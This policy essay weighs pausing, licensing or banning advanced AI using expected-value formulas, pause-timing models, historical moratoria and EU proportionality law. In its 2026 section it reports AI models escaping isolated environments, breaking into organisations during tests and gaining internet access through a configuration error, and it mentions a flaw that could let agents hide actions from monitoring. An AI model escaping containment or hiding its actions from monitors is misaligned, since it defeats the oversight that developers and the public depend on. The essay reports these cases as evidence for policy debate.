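Suppose a government has to decide whether to allow an advanced AI system. Allowing a safe system is worth 100 units, and allowing a dangerous one causes a loss of 1,000. Waiting a year lowers the value of a safe system to 95, but by the end of that year tests will show whether the system is safe.

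| Choice | If the system is safe | If it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it now | 100 | −1,000 |
| Ban it forever | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 95 | 0 |

If there is an 8% chance that the system is dangerous, allowing it now is worth 12 units on average and banning it is worth nothing. Waiting is worth 87, because the government gets the 95 units in 92% of cases and avoids the disaster in the rest. The option value is the difference between waiting and allowing it now, or 75 units. A permanent ban is better than immediate approval only if the chance of danger is above 9.1%, while waiting is better if the chance is above 0.5%.

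That low figure depends on how accurate the tests are. If they detect only half of dangerous systems, p* for waiting rises to 1%. If they also wrongly flag one safe system in twenty as dangerous, and the government bans those systems forever, it rises to 1.9%. If the year of waiting produces no evidence and makes the system no safer, waiting only delays the same risk, and no probability of catastrophe justifies it. The same is true if the government would allow the system whatever the tests showed.

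The argument also assumes that a pause is easier to undo than a launch. Extinction is permanent, but so are deaths during a delay, and a country that loses its lead may never regain it. Much of the evidence about dangerous systems comes from building and testing them, so a rule that delays release but allows experiments may keep more of the option value than one that stops all training, though it leaves people exposed to accidents during the experiments.

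### How long should a pause last?

Bostrom calculates the launch date that would give people alive today the most remaining years of life. In his model, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year until somebody launches superintelligence, and a 0.07% chance afterwards. The launch may also kill everyone, but safety research lowers that risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes sense as long as another month of research saves more lives on average than are lost to ordinary causes during that month.

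His formula for the best date implies that any wait at all is worthwhile only if

p > (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

Here m0 and m1 are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The table gives his best waiting times for four levels of initial risk. The last column gives the lowest risk at which waiting is better under the formula.

| Risk removed per year | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | p* for any wait |
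|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 97% |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 0.5% |

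Very fast and very slow safety progress both tend to favour short waits. If research removes 99% of the risk each year, a few months remove most of it, and waiting longer means more deaths for little extra safety. If research removes 1% a year, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, unless the initial risk is above 69%. Long waits make sense when research takes years but reduces the risk enough to justify those deaths. With a 50% initial risk, the longest wait in the table occurs when research removes 10% of the risk a year. With an 80% initial risk, there is so much risk to remove that even 1% a year justifies waiting 14.3 years.

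These figures overstate the harm of waiting. The 2.5% annual death rate comes from dividing one by the average person's 40 remaining years, but most people alive today won't die for decades. The world's actual death rate is about 0.75% a year. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, using the actual rate lowers the p* needed to justify any wait from 19% to 6%. With a 20% initial risk, the best wait grows from eight months to more than eight years, even if the death rate rises to 1% as today's population ages.

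The results also depend on the discount rate, the quality of life after launch and people's aversion to risk. If the initial risk is 50% and research reduces it by 1% a year, Bostrom would launch immediately without discounting. With a 3% discount rate he would wait 29 years, but if life after the launch is also twice as good, he would again launch immediately. Adding a typical degree of risk aversion makes the best wait 4.4 years. The risk can still be high at the best time to launch. Under the same assumptions, but with research that removes 10% of the risk each year, people who start with a 50% risk should launch when it has fallen to about 21%.

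Bostrom's preference for a brief pause after human-level AI exists comes from a version of his model in which the speed of safety progress varies. Once researchers have such a system, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. If the system existed now, the best pause would be 3.6 months at an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends when the rate of risk reduction drops, so their lengths mostly reflect the schedule he assumed.

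In another case, human-level AI is five years away but developers could build it sooner. At a 20% risk, the best policy is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. This assumes that the finished system is harmless until launch, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. If human-level AI could escape in the same way, building it sooner would bring the danger forward too.

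### Early pauses and the compute overhang

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* spreads the danger over an 18-month takeoff period, and favours pausing early because early safety research protects every later stage. If the developer pauses for the first 12 months, moves its research computing to safety, and then follows its original path, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. Pausing becomes less useful as time passes, because the systems already in use are more dangerous and less of the danger lies ahead. From month 16.7, another month of this kind of pause raises the risk. If the developer instead uses all its computing to serve customers during the pause, another month raises the risk from month 14.8.

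Gan's model gives results closer to Bostrom's view if stronger AI makes safety research more productive. Suppose research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period, and half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by then. The best time to begin a pause is then month 9.2. Pausing at that point lowers the probability by 47.9 percentage points, and pausing immediately lowers it by 44.8, so starting too early makes little difference. A slower takeoff also favours a later start. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the best time for a leading country to pause alone is the very beginning if the takeoff period lasts 18 months, but month 14.8 if it lasts 36.

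These comparisons assume that a pause does not change the pace of development afterwards. In practice, computing power will keep growing during a pause unless the rules also limit chips and data centres. In Gan's scenario, it doubles every six months. After a year's pause, a developer has four times as much computing power and can do research twice as fast as when it stopped. If it resumes at full speed, it finishes the takeoff period in month 23, compared with month 18 without a pause. Because of this compute overhang, the 12-month pause delays the end of the period by only about five months, and the later stages go by faster than they would have without a pause.

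Gan finds that an overhang can make development less dangerous, although people usually worry that it would do the opposite. Even if safety research makes the technology no safer, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%. This is because the early systems are fairly safe to keep using, and the developer later spends less time with each of the more dangerous ones. The pause adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard while it lasts and removes 0.20 afterwards. A pause that begins after about month 12.8 raises the risk, because the developer spends the year with a much more dangerous system.

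The 4.72 points and the cut-off at month 12.8 apply only to this case, where safety research is useless and computing power is growing. They also depend on the model's assumption that moving faster doesn't increase the total step hazard, the danger of training stronger systems. Gan accepts that faster progress after a pause could increase the risk if rushed developers make more mistakes or miss more warnings.

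A regulator could prevent the rush by limiting the speed of AI development when the pause ends. In the scenario, a developer normally uses half its computing power for research that makes AI more capable. After its computing power grows for a year, an eighth of it is enough to make the same advances at the originally planned speed. The developer could use the rest for safety research or to serve customers. But every advance would arrive a year late, so preventing the rush increases the losses from the pause.

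### What if a temporary measure doesn't end?

Suppose a one-year restriction comes up for renewal every year, and legislators renew it with probability r each time. It lasts at least one term, has a probability r of lasting a second, r² of lasting a third, and so on. Adding these up gives an expected length of

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

That is two terms if r is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9, and twenty if it is 0.95. A small error in r therefore matters much more for a restriction that legislators nearly always renew than for one that will probably lapse.

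Suppose the first year removes 10% of the risk and later years remove no more. If AI would prevent all deaths, p* is 6.5% when the restriction ends on time. It rises to about 12% if r is 0.5 and 41% if r is 0.9. The last two figures would be lower if research in the later years removed more risk, but each year would probably remove less than the one before as the easier problems ran out.

Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can do more expected harm than the planned delay. If superintelligence would raise life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's simplest model, banning it forever would take away 97% as much life as extinction would. A 1% chance of a permanent ban is therefore as bad as nearly a full percentage point of extinction risk, compared with 0.7 points for the planned year. Including the chance of a permanent ban raises p* from 6.5% to about 14%. The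 ban would be a much smaller loss to someone who expects AI to bring only modest benefits.

Bostrom gives two reasons why people might keep postponing a launch. They may treat an immediate danger as much worse than a distant one, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Or younger people may replace those in charge as they age, so that the people deciding are always healthy enough to prefer waiting. He thinks competition would probably keep the delay from lasting indefinitely, unless a single developer or an international body controlled the timing.

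The strongest pauses are less likely to end on their own. A leading company that stops alone has to restart when its rivals catch up. A tightly enforced international ban removes more of the risk because nobody can carry on elsewhere, but it also removes the competition that might otherwise end it.

### Four restrictions on other technologies

Biologists once paused some genetic research and ended the moratorium within a year. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that the resulting bacteria might spread drug resistance or cause cancer. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. US guidelines followed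 in 1976, and officials loosened them over the next few years as experience made the original fears look exaggerated.

Another pause in biology lasted longer. In October 2014, after accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding some "gain-of-function" research, experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to spread. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy for reviewing such work, which it did in December 2017, more than three years later. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but officials let ten of them resume before it ended, which made it less disruptive but also less effective.

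The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land lasted far longer. The Federal Aviation Administration introduced it in 1973 because of sonic booms, and gave it no expiry date. The rule limited speed instead of noise, so even a quiet supersonic aircraft would have broken it. President Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025, 52 years later. The ban shows how long an open-ended rule can last, but it is weaker evidence of how often legislators renew temporary ones.

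Germany's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident is a better example of a temporary measure that became permanent. In March 2011, the government shut the country's seven oldest reactors for three months. They never returned to service, and that summer parliament voted to phase out nuclear power.

Four cases are too few to estimate r reliably, but they suggest that a moratorium is easier to end if it is narrow and somebody is responsible for writing the rules that will replace it. In both biology cases, scientists also wanted to return to their experiments. AI companies would have an even stronger reason to push for the end of a pause, and far more money to spend on lobbying. Public fear could make a pause harder to end, as it did in Germany, especially if the pause followed a serious accident.

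### The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Pauses by AI companies have so far been short. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused for two weeks the training that prepares its models for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

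At the end of that month, Anthropic reported a narrower pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In July, it had disclosed that its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It then resumed training on 1 October,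 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The September pause probably cost little compared with a moratorium. If each year's new models are worth $400 billion a year to their users, delaying a third of them by 11 days costs about $4 billion. If the fixes removed 0.1% of the extinction risk, p* is about 0.1%, counting only American lives. The actual cost could be much lower, since OpenAI could continue other work and might make up some of the lost time.

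This is good evidence that a short pause can produce useful information, because OpenAI found flaws that it would otherwise have left open. It is weaker evidence that a short pause can make a model's goals safer, which may take much longer than repairing the environment around it. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was ready to restart. When a company pauses voluntarily, ending too soon is probably a greater danger than never ending. In October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

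### Should a restriction end on a date or on a condition?

Ending a restriction on a fixed date limits the delay but leaves the effect on safety uncertain, while waiting until a condition is met, such as passing a test, makes the effect on safety more certain but the delay harder to predict. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a cap on monthly risk delays development by 12 months in the main scenario, 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A 12-month pause lasts 12 months in every case, but it improves safety less when research is less productive.

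A government that promises both a safe level of risk and a short delay might have to break one of those promises. In the same scenario, no rule can guarantee both the cap and a maximum delay of a year if safety research might be less than 57% as productive as assumed, and its actual productivity is unknown.

A condition can still be better than a date if the evidence is informative. Bostrom compares waiting for a fixed time with repeated safety tests, which more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. In one of his eight scenarios, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. In another, it lengthens the wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the risk from 20.2% to 17.3%. By his measure, people are better off with testing in both scenarios, because it lets safer systems launch sooner and holds dangerous ones back for longer.

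How long a restriction lasts depends heavily on how the condition for lifting it is worded. OpenAI's agents could search for ways out of a restricted environment, and engineers could fix what they found in 11 days. But a requirement to prove that an AI system will never deceive anyone could last indefinitely, since nobody knows how to prove it. Suppose developers have a 60% chance of passing a test each year, but there is a 5% chance that no system can ever pass. If AI would prevent all deaths and bring the 1,400-year life expectancy, the restriction would have to reduce the probability of catastrophe by about 1.1 percentage points to justify the ordinary delay, and by another 4.9 points to justify the chance of a permanent ban.

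Adding a five-year limit would cut that 4.9 points to less than 0.2. But it would also release systems that had failed the test for five years, and these might be the most dangerous. A legislature could instead hold a vote at the end of the fifth year, after independent evaluators had published their findings. It would also have to decide in advance what happens if the vote is deadlocked. Under a sunset clause, a restriction ends on a set date unless legislators renew it, so opponents only need to block the vote to end it. If the restriction continues by default, supporters only need to block the vote to keep it.

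## What does the legal principle of proportionality require?

A company harmed by a licensing law or a moratorium could challenge it in court. In the European Union, judges would ask whether the restriction was proportionate. A restriction is proportionate if it helps to achieve its aim, no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim as well, and the harm it causes is not out of proportion to the aim. Courts would be unlikely to calculate p*, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the restriction.

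For a danger as uncertain as AI catastrophe, proportionality works mainly as a limit on the precautionary principle, which lets governments act against a serious threat before scientists have proved it. Without some limit, the principle could justify banning almost anything. Its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) describes the principle as a basis for action when uncertainty prevents a full cost-benefit analysis.

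### The European Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the EU's executive intended to set that limit. Scientists first evaluate the danger as completely as they can. Politicians then decide how much risk society should accept and choose measures proportional to the chosen level of protection. The options range from funding research or informing the public to a total ban, which the Commission thought would be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others.

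Measures should not aim at zero risk, and officials should consider less restrictive alternatives that protect people equally well. They must also consider harm that might appear only after decades or affect future generations. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the 7% discount rate in US guidance.

The guidelines also require consistency, meaning a precaution should resemble the measures already in force in similar areas where the science is complete. Nuclear power is a rough comparison for AI. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI, about 0.1% a year, is ten times the US limit on the risk of core damage at a reactor, and the harm would be far greater. Someone who accepts that estimate could reasonably call it inconsistent to license reactors but not frontier models. But engineers can calculate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts, while Ord's figure is a personal judgment,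 which weakens the comparison.

Officials must compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of doing nothing, using an economic cost-benefit analysis where appropriate and feasible. They can also consider whether the public will accept a measure, and they should give health more weight than economic interests, though the Commission didn't say how much more. The Commission wanted regular reviews, but it based when a precautionary measure should end on scientific progress instead of a fixed date, so a moratorium could last as long as the evidence stayed inconclusive and the risk seemed too high.

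### A ban on antibiotics in animal feed

*The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), a Court of Justice case, sets out the standard form of the proportionality test that EU judges use. A ban must be suitable for its purpose and necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would work. Its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to its aims.

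In December 1998, the EU banned four antibiotics that farmers gave to animals in small doses to make them grow faster. Doctors used the same drugs, and officials feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people. Nobody had proved that this was happening. Two manufacturers, Pfizer and Alpharma, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to overturn the ban, and both lost in September 2002.

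The Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002) shows how the test works. Alpharma first argued that the ban would backfire because sick animals would need stronger antibiotics. In the formula, that would make the measure's effectiveness, e, negative. The judges looked at Sweden, which had banned antibiotics in feed in 1986. Animal health suffered for about three years, but then farmers improved hygiene and total antibiotic use fell. The judges accepted that Sweden's less intensive farms were an imperfect guide to the rest of Europe, but still found the ban suitable enough to uphold.

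Alpharma also proposed two lighter measures. The first was to stop people buying antibiotics without a prescription. The court replied that overuse in human medicine was a separate risk, so reducing it would add to the ban's protection but couldn't replace the ban. The second was a phase-out, which the court rejected because resistance is almost irreversible once it develops.

In weighing the ban's disadvantages, the judges noted that farmers could manage without the drugs, though at a higher cost, and that four other antibiotics remained legal. The ban was provisional and gave businesses six months to adjust. The court held that protecting public health could justify even substantial losses for some companies. It called cost-benefit analysis "a particular expression of the principle of proportionality", but it was satisfied with national and international reports that discussed the economic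 effects, and it did not require an estimate of the probability of harm or of the harm's monetary value.

The judgment mentions a "critical probability threshold" above which the authorities should act. The court left the authorities to choose this threshold, whereas p* follows from a measure's cost, its effectiveness and the loss it would prevent. In Pfizer's case, the authorities had gone against their own scientific committee, which saw no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, defends the court's approach because deciding which risks are acceptable is a political question. Officials who reject scientific advice must still give reasons of a comparable scientific standard.

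The court also required more than "mere conjecture". There had been very little research on Alpharma's drug, so officials relied on experiments with other antibiotics, and one of Alpharma's own experts accepted that a public authority could do this. Similarly, a government could use tests of today's AI systems and incidents such as the Hugging Face attack as evidence about more powerful systems. This is a good argument for rules against agents escaping their test environments but a weaker one about extinction, because scientists had already documented some resistant bacteria passing from animals to people, while nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape human control.

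New evidence can make a restriction easier to defend. In another case from 2002, the Court of First Instance annulled decisions against a group of appetite suppressants because the Commission had relied on the same data as in 1996, when it reached a different conclusion. The Court of Justice later upheld the annulment for a different reason, that the Commission had lacked the power to make the decisions.

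### How the courts' test differs from the formula

A measure must have some effect to be suitable, so one with zero or negative effectiveness fails both the test and the formula. The two treat cheaper alternatives differently. In the earlier example with a loss of 1,000, one measure costs 50 and removes 40% of the risk, and another costs 10 and removes 35%. If the probability of catastrophe is 15%, the second has the higher net benefit under the formula, at 42.5 compared with 10 for the first. But a government that aims for a 40% reduction can still call the first measure necessary, because the second doesn't protect people equally well. The first also passes a simple comparison of costs and benefits, because it prevents an expected loss of 60 and costs 50.

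The courts' test therefore allows a range of measures, while the formula identifies the best one. Judges widen the range by deferring to lawmakers. According to *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017), they usually overturn an EU law only if it is "manifestly disproportionate", but they normally expect a member state to choose the least restrictive means. An EU-wide moratorium would probably be easier to defend in court, then, than the same moratorium in France alone.

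The rule against conjecture can make the law stricter than the formula. The $8 billion measure that removes 1% of the risk is worth its cost if the probability of extinction is just 1 in 100,000, but a court might still strike it down if the only support for that probability was a guess. The difference matters for licences and moratoria, but hardly at all for research grants, because they don't restrict anyone.

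Courts also consider how a measure treats different companies, even if the total cost is the same. Under the Commission's guidelines, officials need an objective reason to treat comparable cases differently. If two models are equally dangerous but only one used enough computing power to need a licence, the developer of that model could claim discrimination. The government could reply that it can measure computing power before training but can't yet measure danger.

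### Steel's two tests

Critics argue that the precautionary principle defeats itself because restrictions can be dangerous too. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes Sunstein's claim that the principle threatens to forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel tries to solve this problem by making proportionality part of the principle. Anyone who uses it has to say how serious a harm must be, how strong the evidence must be, and what precaution should follow. The precaution must be consistent in his sense, meaning that the reasoning used to support it doesn't also rule it out. It must also be efficient, so people should prefer the less costly of the consistent precautions.

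Suppose a government decides to prevent anything that could plausibly kill a million people. Advanced AI meets that standard, but so does a moratorium on developing it. About 62 million people die each year, so if AI could plausibly prevent even a small fraction of those deaths, a year's delay might lead to more than a million additional deaths. The moratorium is therefore inconsistent with the government's own standard.

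The government could raise the threshold of harm to human extinction, so that deaths from delay no longer count. The moratorium would then pass unless it could plausibly cause extinction itself, for instance through a compute overhang or by letting a careless rival take the lead. If it could, the government might demand stronger evidence. The moratorium would pass if the evidence that AI is dangerous met this stricter standard and the evidence that the moratorium would backfire did not. If the evidence for both were equally strong, no standard of evidence would support the moratorium. An international moratorium that also limited chip production would pass more easily, since it would reduce both the overhang and the risk from rivals.

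Consistency can be stricter than the formula. In an earlier example, a one-year pause had a one-in-five chance of causing an overhang, and was justified if the probability of catastrophe was at least 15%. If a plausible route to extinction is enough to rule something out, this pause is ruled out however likely an AI catastrophe is. But consistency can also be too lenient. Under the extinction standard, a moratorium passes whether it leads to a thousand deaths or 60 million. Those deaths matter in the efficiency test only when the moratorium is compared with other precautions, not with doing nothing.

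A moratorium could still fail on efficiency. The well-run licence in the earlier example removes 10% of the risk for $10 billion a year, or $100 billion over ten years. A one-year pause that also removed 10% would cost at least $400 billion in delayed products, so the licence would be the better precaution. If the companies captured the licensing agency and licensing removed only 2% of the risk, the pause might pass on efficiency, because the licence would no longer give the same protection.

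### When is a cost grossly disproportionate?

British law requires employers to reduce risks to their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained this standard in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. It held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Engineers call a risk that meets this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

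Under the British rule, a precaution's cost, C, can be several times its expected benefit, p × e × L, before the employer may refuse. If k is the number of times, or disproportion factor, the measure is due as long as

C ≤ k × p × e × L

Dividing both sides by k × e × L gives

p ≥ C/(keL) = p*/k

A disproportion factor of 10 therefore lowers the required probability to a tenth of p*, or from 0.1% to 0.01% for the $800 billion measure that removes 1% of the risk.

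The effect is smaller when most of the cost is benefits that a catastrophe would destroy anyway. The formula for forgone benefits becomes B/(B + keL), where B is the benefit given up if AI would have gone well, so k divides the required odds of catastrophe, p/(1 − p), instead of the probability itself. The table applies both versions to measures from earlier sections. The first two rows count only American lives, and the last two assume that AI would prevent all deaths or raise life expectancy to 1,400 years.

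| Measure | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reporting rule costing $100 million, e = 0.1% | 0.003% a year | 0.001% a year | 0.0003% a year |
| Licensing with high costs and a captured agency | 0.21% a year | 0.07% a year | 0.02% a year |
| One-year pause, e = 10% | 6.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Permanent ban in Bostrom's simplest model | 97% | 92% | 77% |

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has not fixed a value for k. Its guidance mentions factors suggested at the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 3, someone who accepts Ord's 0.1% a year should support even the expensive, captured licensing system. That system would cost about twice its benefit to Americans, so this result is a reason for caution about k.

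The best argument for a factor above 1 is that an employer who skips a precaution saves money while someone else bears the risk. This argument applies well to an AI company that complains about the cost of audits or reports, but poorly to a moratorium, because much of the harm from a moratorium may fall on patients who die waiting for a treatment. With a factor of 3, saving one person from an AI catastrophe would count as much as saving three from disease, and it is hard to see why it should. A government could instead apply the factor only to companies' costs and count lives equally on both sides.

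### The EU AI Act and its delays

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which are p and L in the formula. But lawmakers sorted uses of AI into categories instead of calculating either quantity. They banned a few practices outright, such as social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour or personal traits and can lead to unfair treatment. High-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, are legal, but providers must manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Chatbot providers mostly have to make clear that users are not talking to a human, and the Act leaves most other uses unregulated.

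This design fits proportionality because heavier duties apply to greater dangers, but it gives much less weight to lost benefits. A system that helps diagnose cancer may be classed as high-risk even if delaying it would lead to many deaths. Benefits matter more in the exceptions to the bans. For example, police may sometimes use live facial recognition in public places to look for a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack.

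*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* criticises the Act for not directly addressing human extinction. The criticism is true of the Act's categories for particular uses of AI, but the Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The EU's 2025 code of practice, which helps developers comply, includes loss of control over AI among those risks.

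In 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what regulators would accept.

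The cost of a duty can therefore depend a lot on when it starts. Suppose compliance costs €1 billion a year without standards and €400 million with them, and the duties prevent €700 million of harm a year either way. The duties are then worth their cost only once the standards exist. The delay would still leave people exposed to that harm, and the companies that lobbied for it had an interest in exaggerating their costs.

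The Omnibus is weak evidence of whether EU lawmakers think precautions against catastrophe cost too much, because the high-risk duties mostly concern harms such as discrimination and unsafe products, and the duties to manage systemic risks were already in force.

### Does international law require governments to act?

EU courts mostly use proportionality to decide what governments may do. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law also sets minimum duties for governments, including a duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They think the precautionary principle is now a general principle that covers AI, because treaties have extended it from the environment to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. In 2011, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to states' duty of due diligence,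 and held that this duty applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Warnings from many AI experts would arguably meet that standard.

The argument also draws on human rights law, partly because it has courts that can hear complaints. States have a duty to protect the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights has used the precautionary principle to interpret a related right. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), it held that Romania had violated people's right to private and family life by failing to properly assess certain industrial risks and inform the public.

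However, a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. At least one scholar thinks it still applies only to the environment. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden also want AI developers to have to prove that their products are safe before selling them. But in a 2010 case about a river treaty, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

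The case law therefore supports a duty to investigate AI's dangers and warn people about them more strongly than a duty to license or halt its development. Investigation and warnings are also among the cheapest responses, so governments could justify them even if the probability of catastrophe were very low.

The legal argument also relies on the distinction between cost-effectiveness and cost-benefit analysis, because the Rio Declaration calls only for "cost-effective" measures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* supports this argument by citing the Commission's guidelines, which describe proportionality as more than an economic cost-benefit analysis. But in the same guidelines the Commission asks for such an analysis where feasible, and the judges in Alpharma's case treated it as part of proportionality. So in EU law, the cost of a moratorium matters even if no cheaper measure would achieve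 the same result.

The argument also draws on Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which calls for a large margin of safety when nobody can estimate the probability of a potential catastrophe. A margin of safety works much like the disproportion factor, k, because it justifies spending more than the expected benefit. Without a number for the margin, the principle can't show whether a licence is enough or a moratorium is too much.

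McGinnis objects that AI's benefits are certain, while experts disagree about whether it threatens human existence. He would postpone regulation aimed at this threat until regulators know more, and he asks why the precautionary principle should discount the benefits of innovation more heavily than the risks of harm. He adds that blocking progress may itself cause harm, which is close to Steel's consistency test.

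But some of the cheaper responses, such as reporting rules and safety research, would help produce the knowledge that McGinnis wants regulators to wait for. Certainty also matters less than he implies. A certain gain of $1 billion is worth less than avoiding a 1-in-a-million chance of losing $3.4 quadrillion, the value of all American lives in the earlier examples. McGinnis could reply that nobody knows whether the chance is 1 in a million or 1 in a billion, and at 1 in a billion the certain gain would be worth about 300 times as much as avoiding the risk.

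## Can the comparison guide decisions when every number in it is uncertain?

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe (p), a measure's effectiveness (e) and its cost could each be wrong by a factor of ten. If all three are off by that much in the measure's favor, its benefit relative to its cost is a thousand times lower than it appears. Someone who already wants a moratorium can justify it by assuming a high p, a high e and modest benefits from AI, and an opponent can reject it by assuming the reverse, so each conclusion only reflects the assumptions behind it.

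### The case against using the probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the estimates of p are unreliable enough on their own to rule the method out. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay for their newsletter, they argue that a government should be able to explain a probability to the public before using it to restrict anyone's freedom. They don't think anyone can do this for the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

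Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rest on personal judgment. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but they have no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. People's judgments of the risk vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and a quarter of superforecasters put it very close to zero.

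Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' track records can't show whose judgment to trust, because ordinary scoring methods barely penalise people who overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the other is better.

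A more direct check would need far fewer forecasts. If the cautious forecaster in the example gave 2,000 events a 1% chance each, about ten would happen instead of the expected twenty. But nobody has a record of 2,000 forecasts about anything like human extinction, so the objection still holds for AI.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks. They accept that other biases may make the estimates too low, but leave those out because they think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict AI. A view about who should have to justify a policy doesn't make a low estimate any better supported than a high one.

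### Resilience instead of restriction

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extend the objection to the other numbers. They argue that nobody can reliably measure the benefits a restriction would forgo, and that it is uncertain even whether the restriction would raise or lower risk. For example, licensing might concentrate AI in a few companies, so that a flaw in one model could affect everyone who relies on it.

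They prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Their suggestions include early warning systems, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. They expect these to help whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or something much more dangerous.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 update from the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets a higher bar for measures that act before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. A licensing law passed by Congress would follow normal procedure, but it would still restrict companies in advance for harm that others might do with their models.

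Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access to advanced AI might give defenders time to prepare. But they think it would give them only a few months, because freely available models are not far behind the best ones. They would use that time to strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that this needs many agencies to work well together, and that the US government is not known for such coordination.

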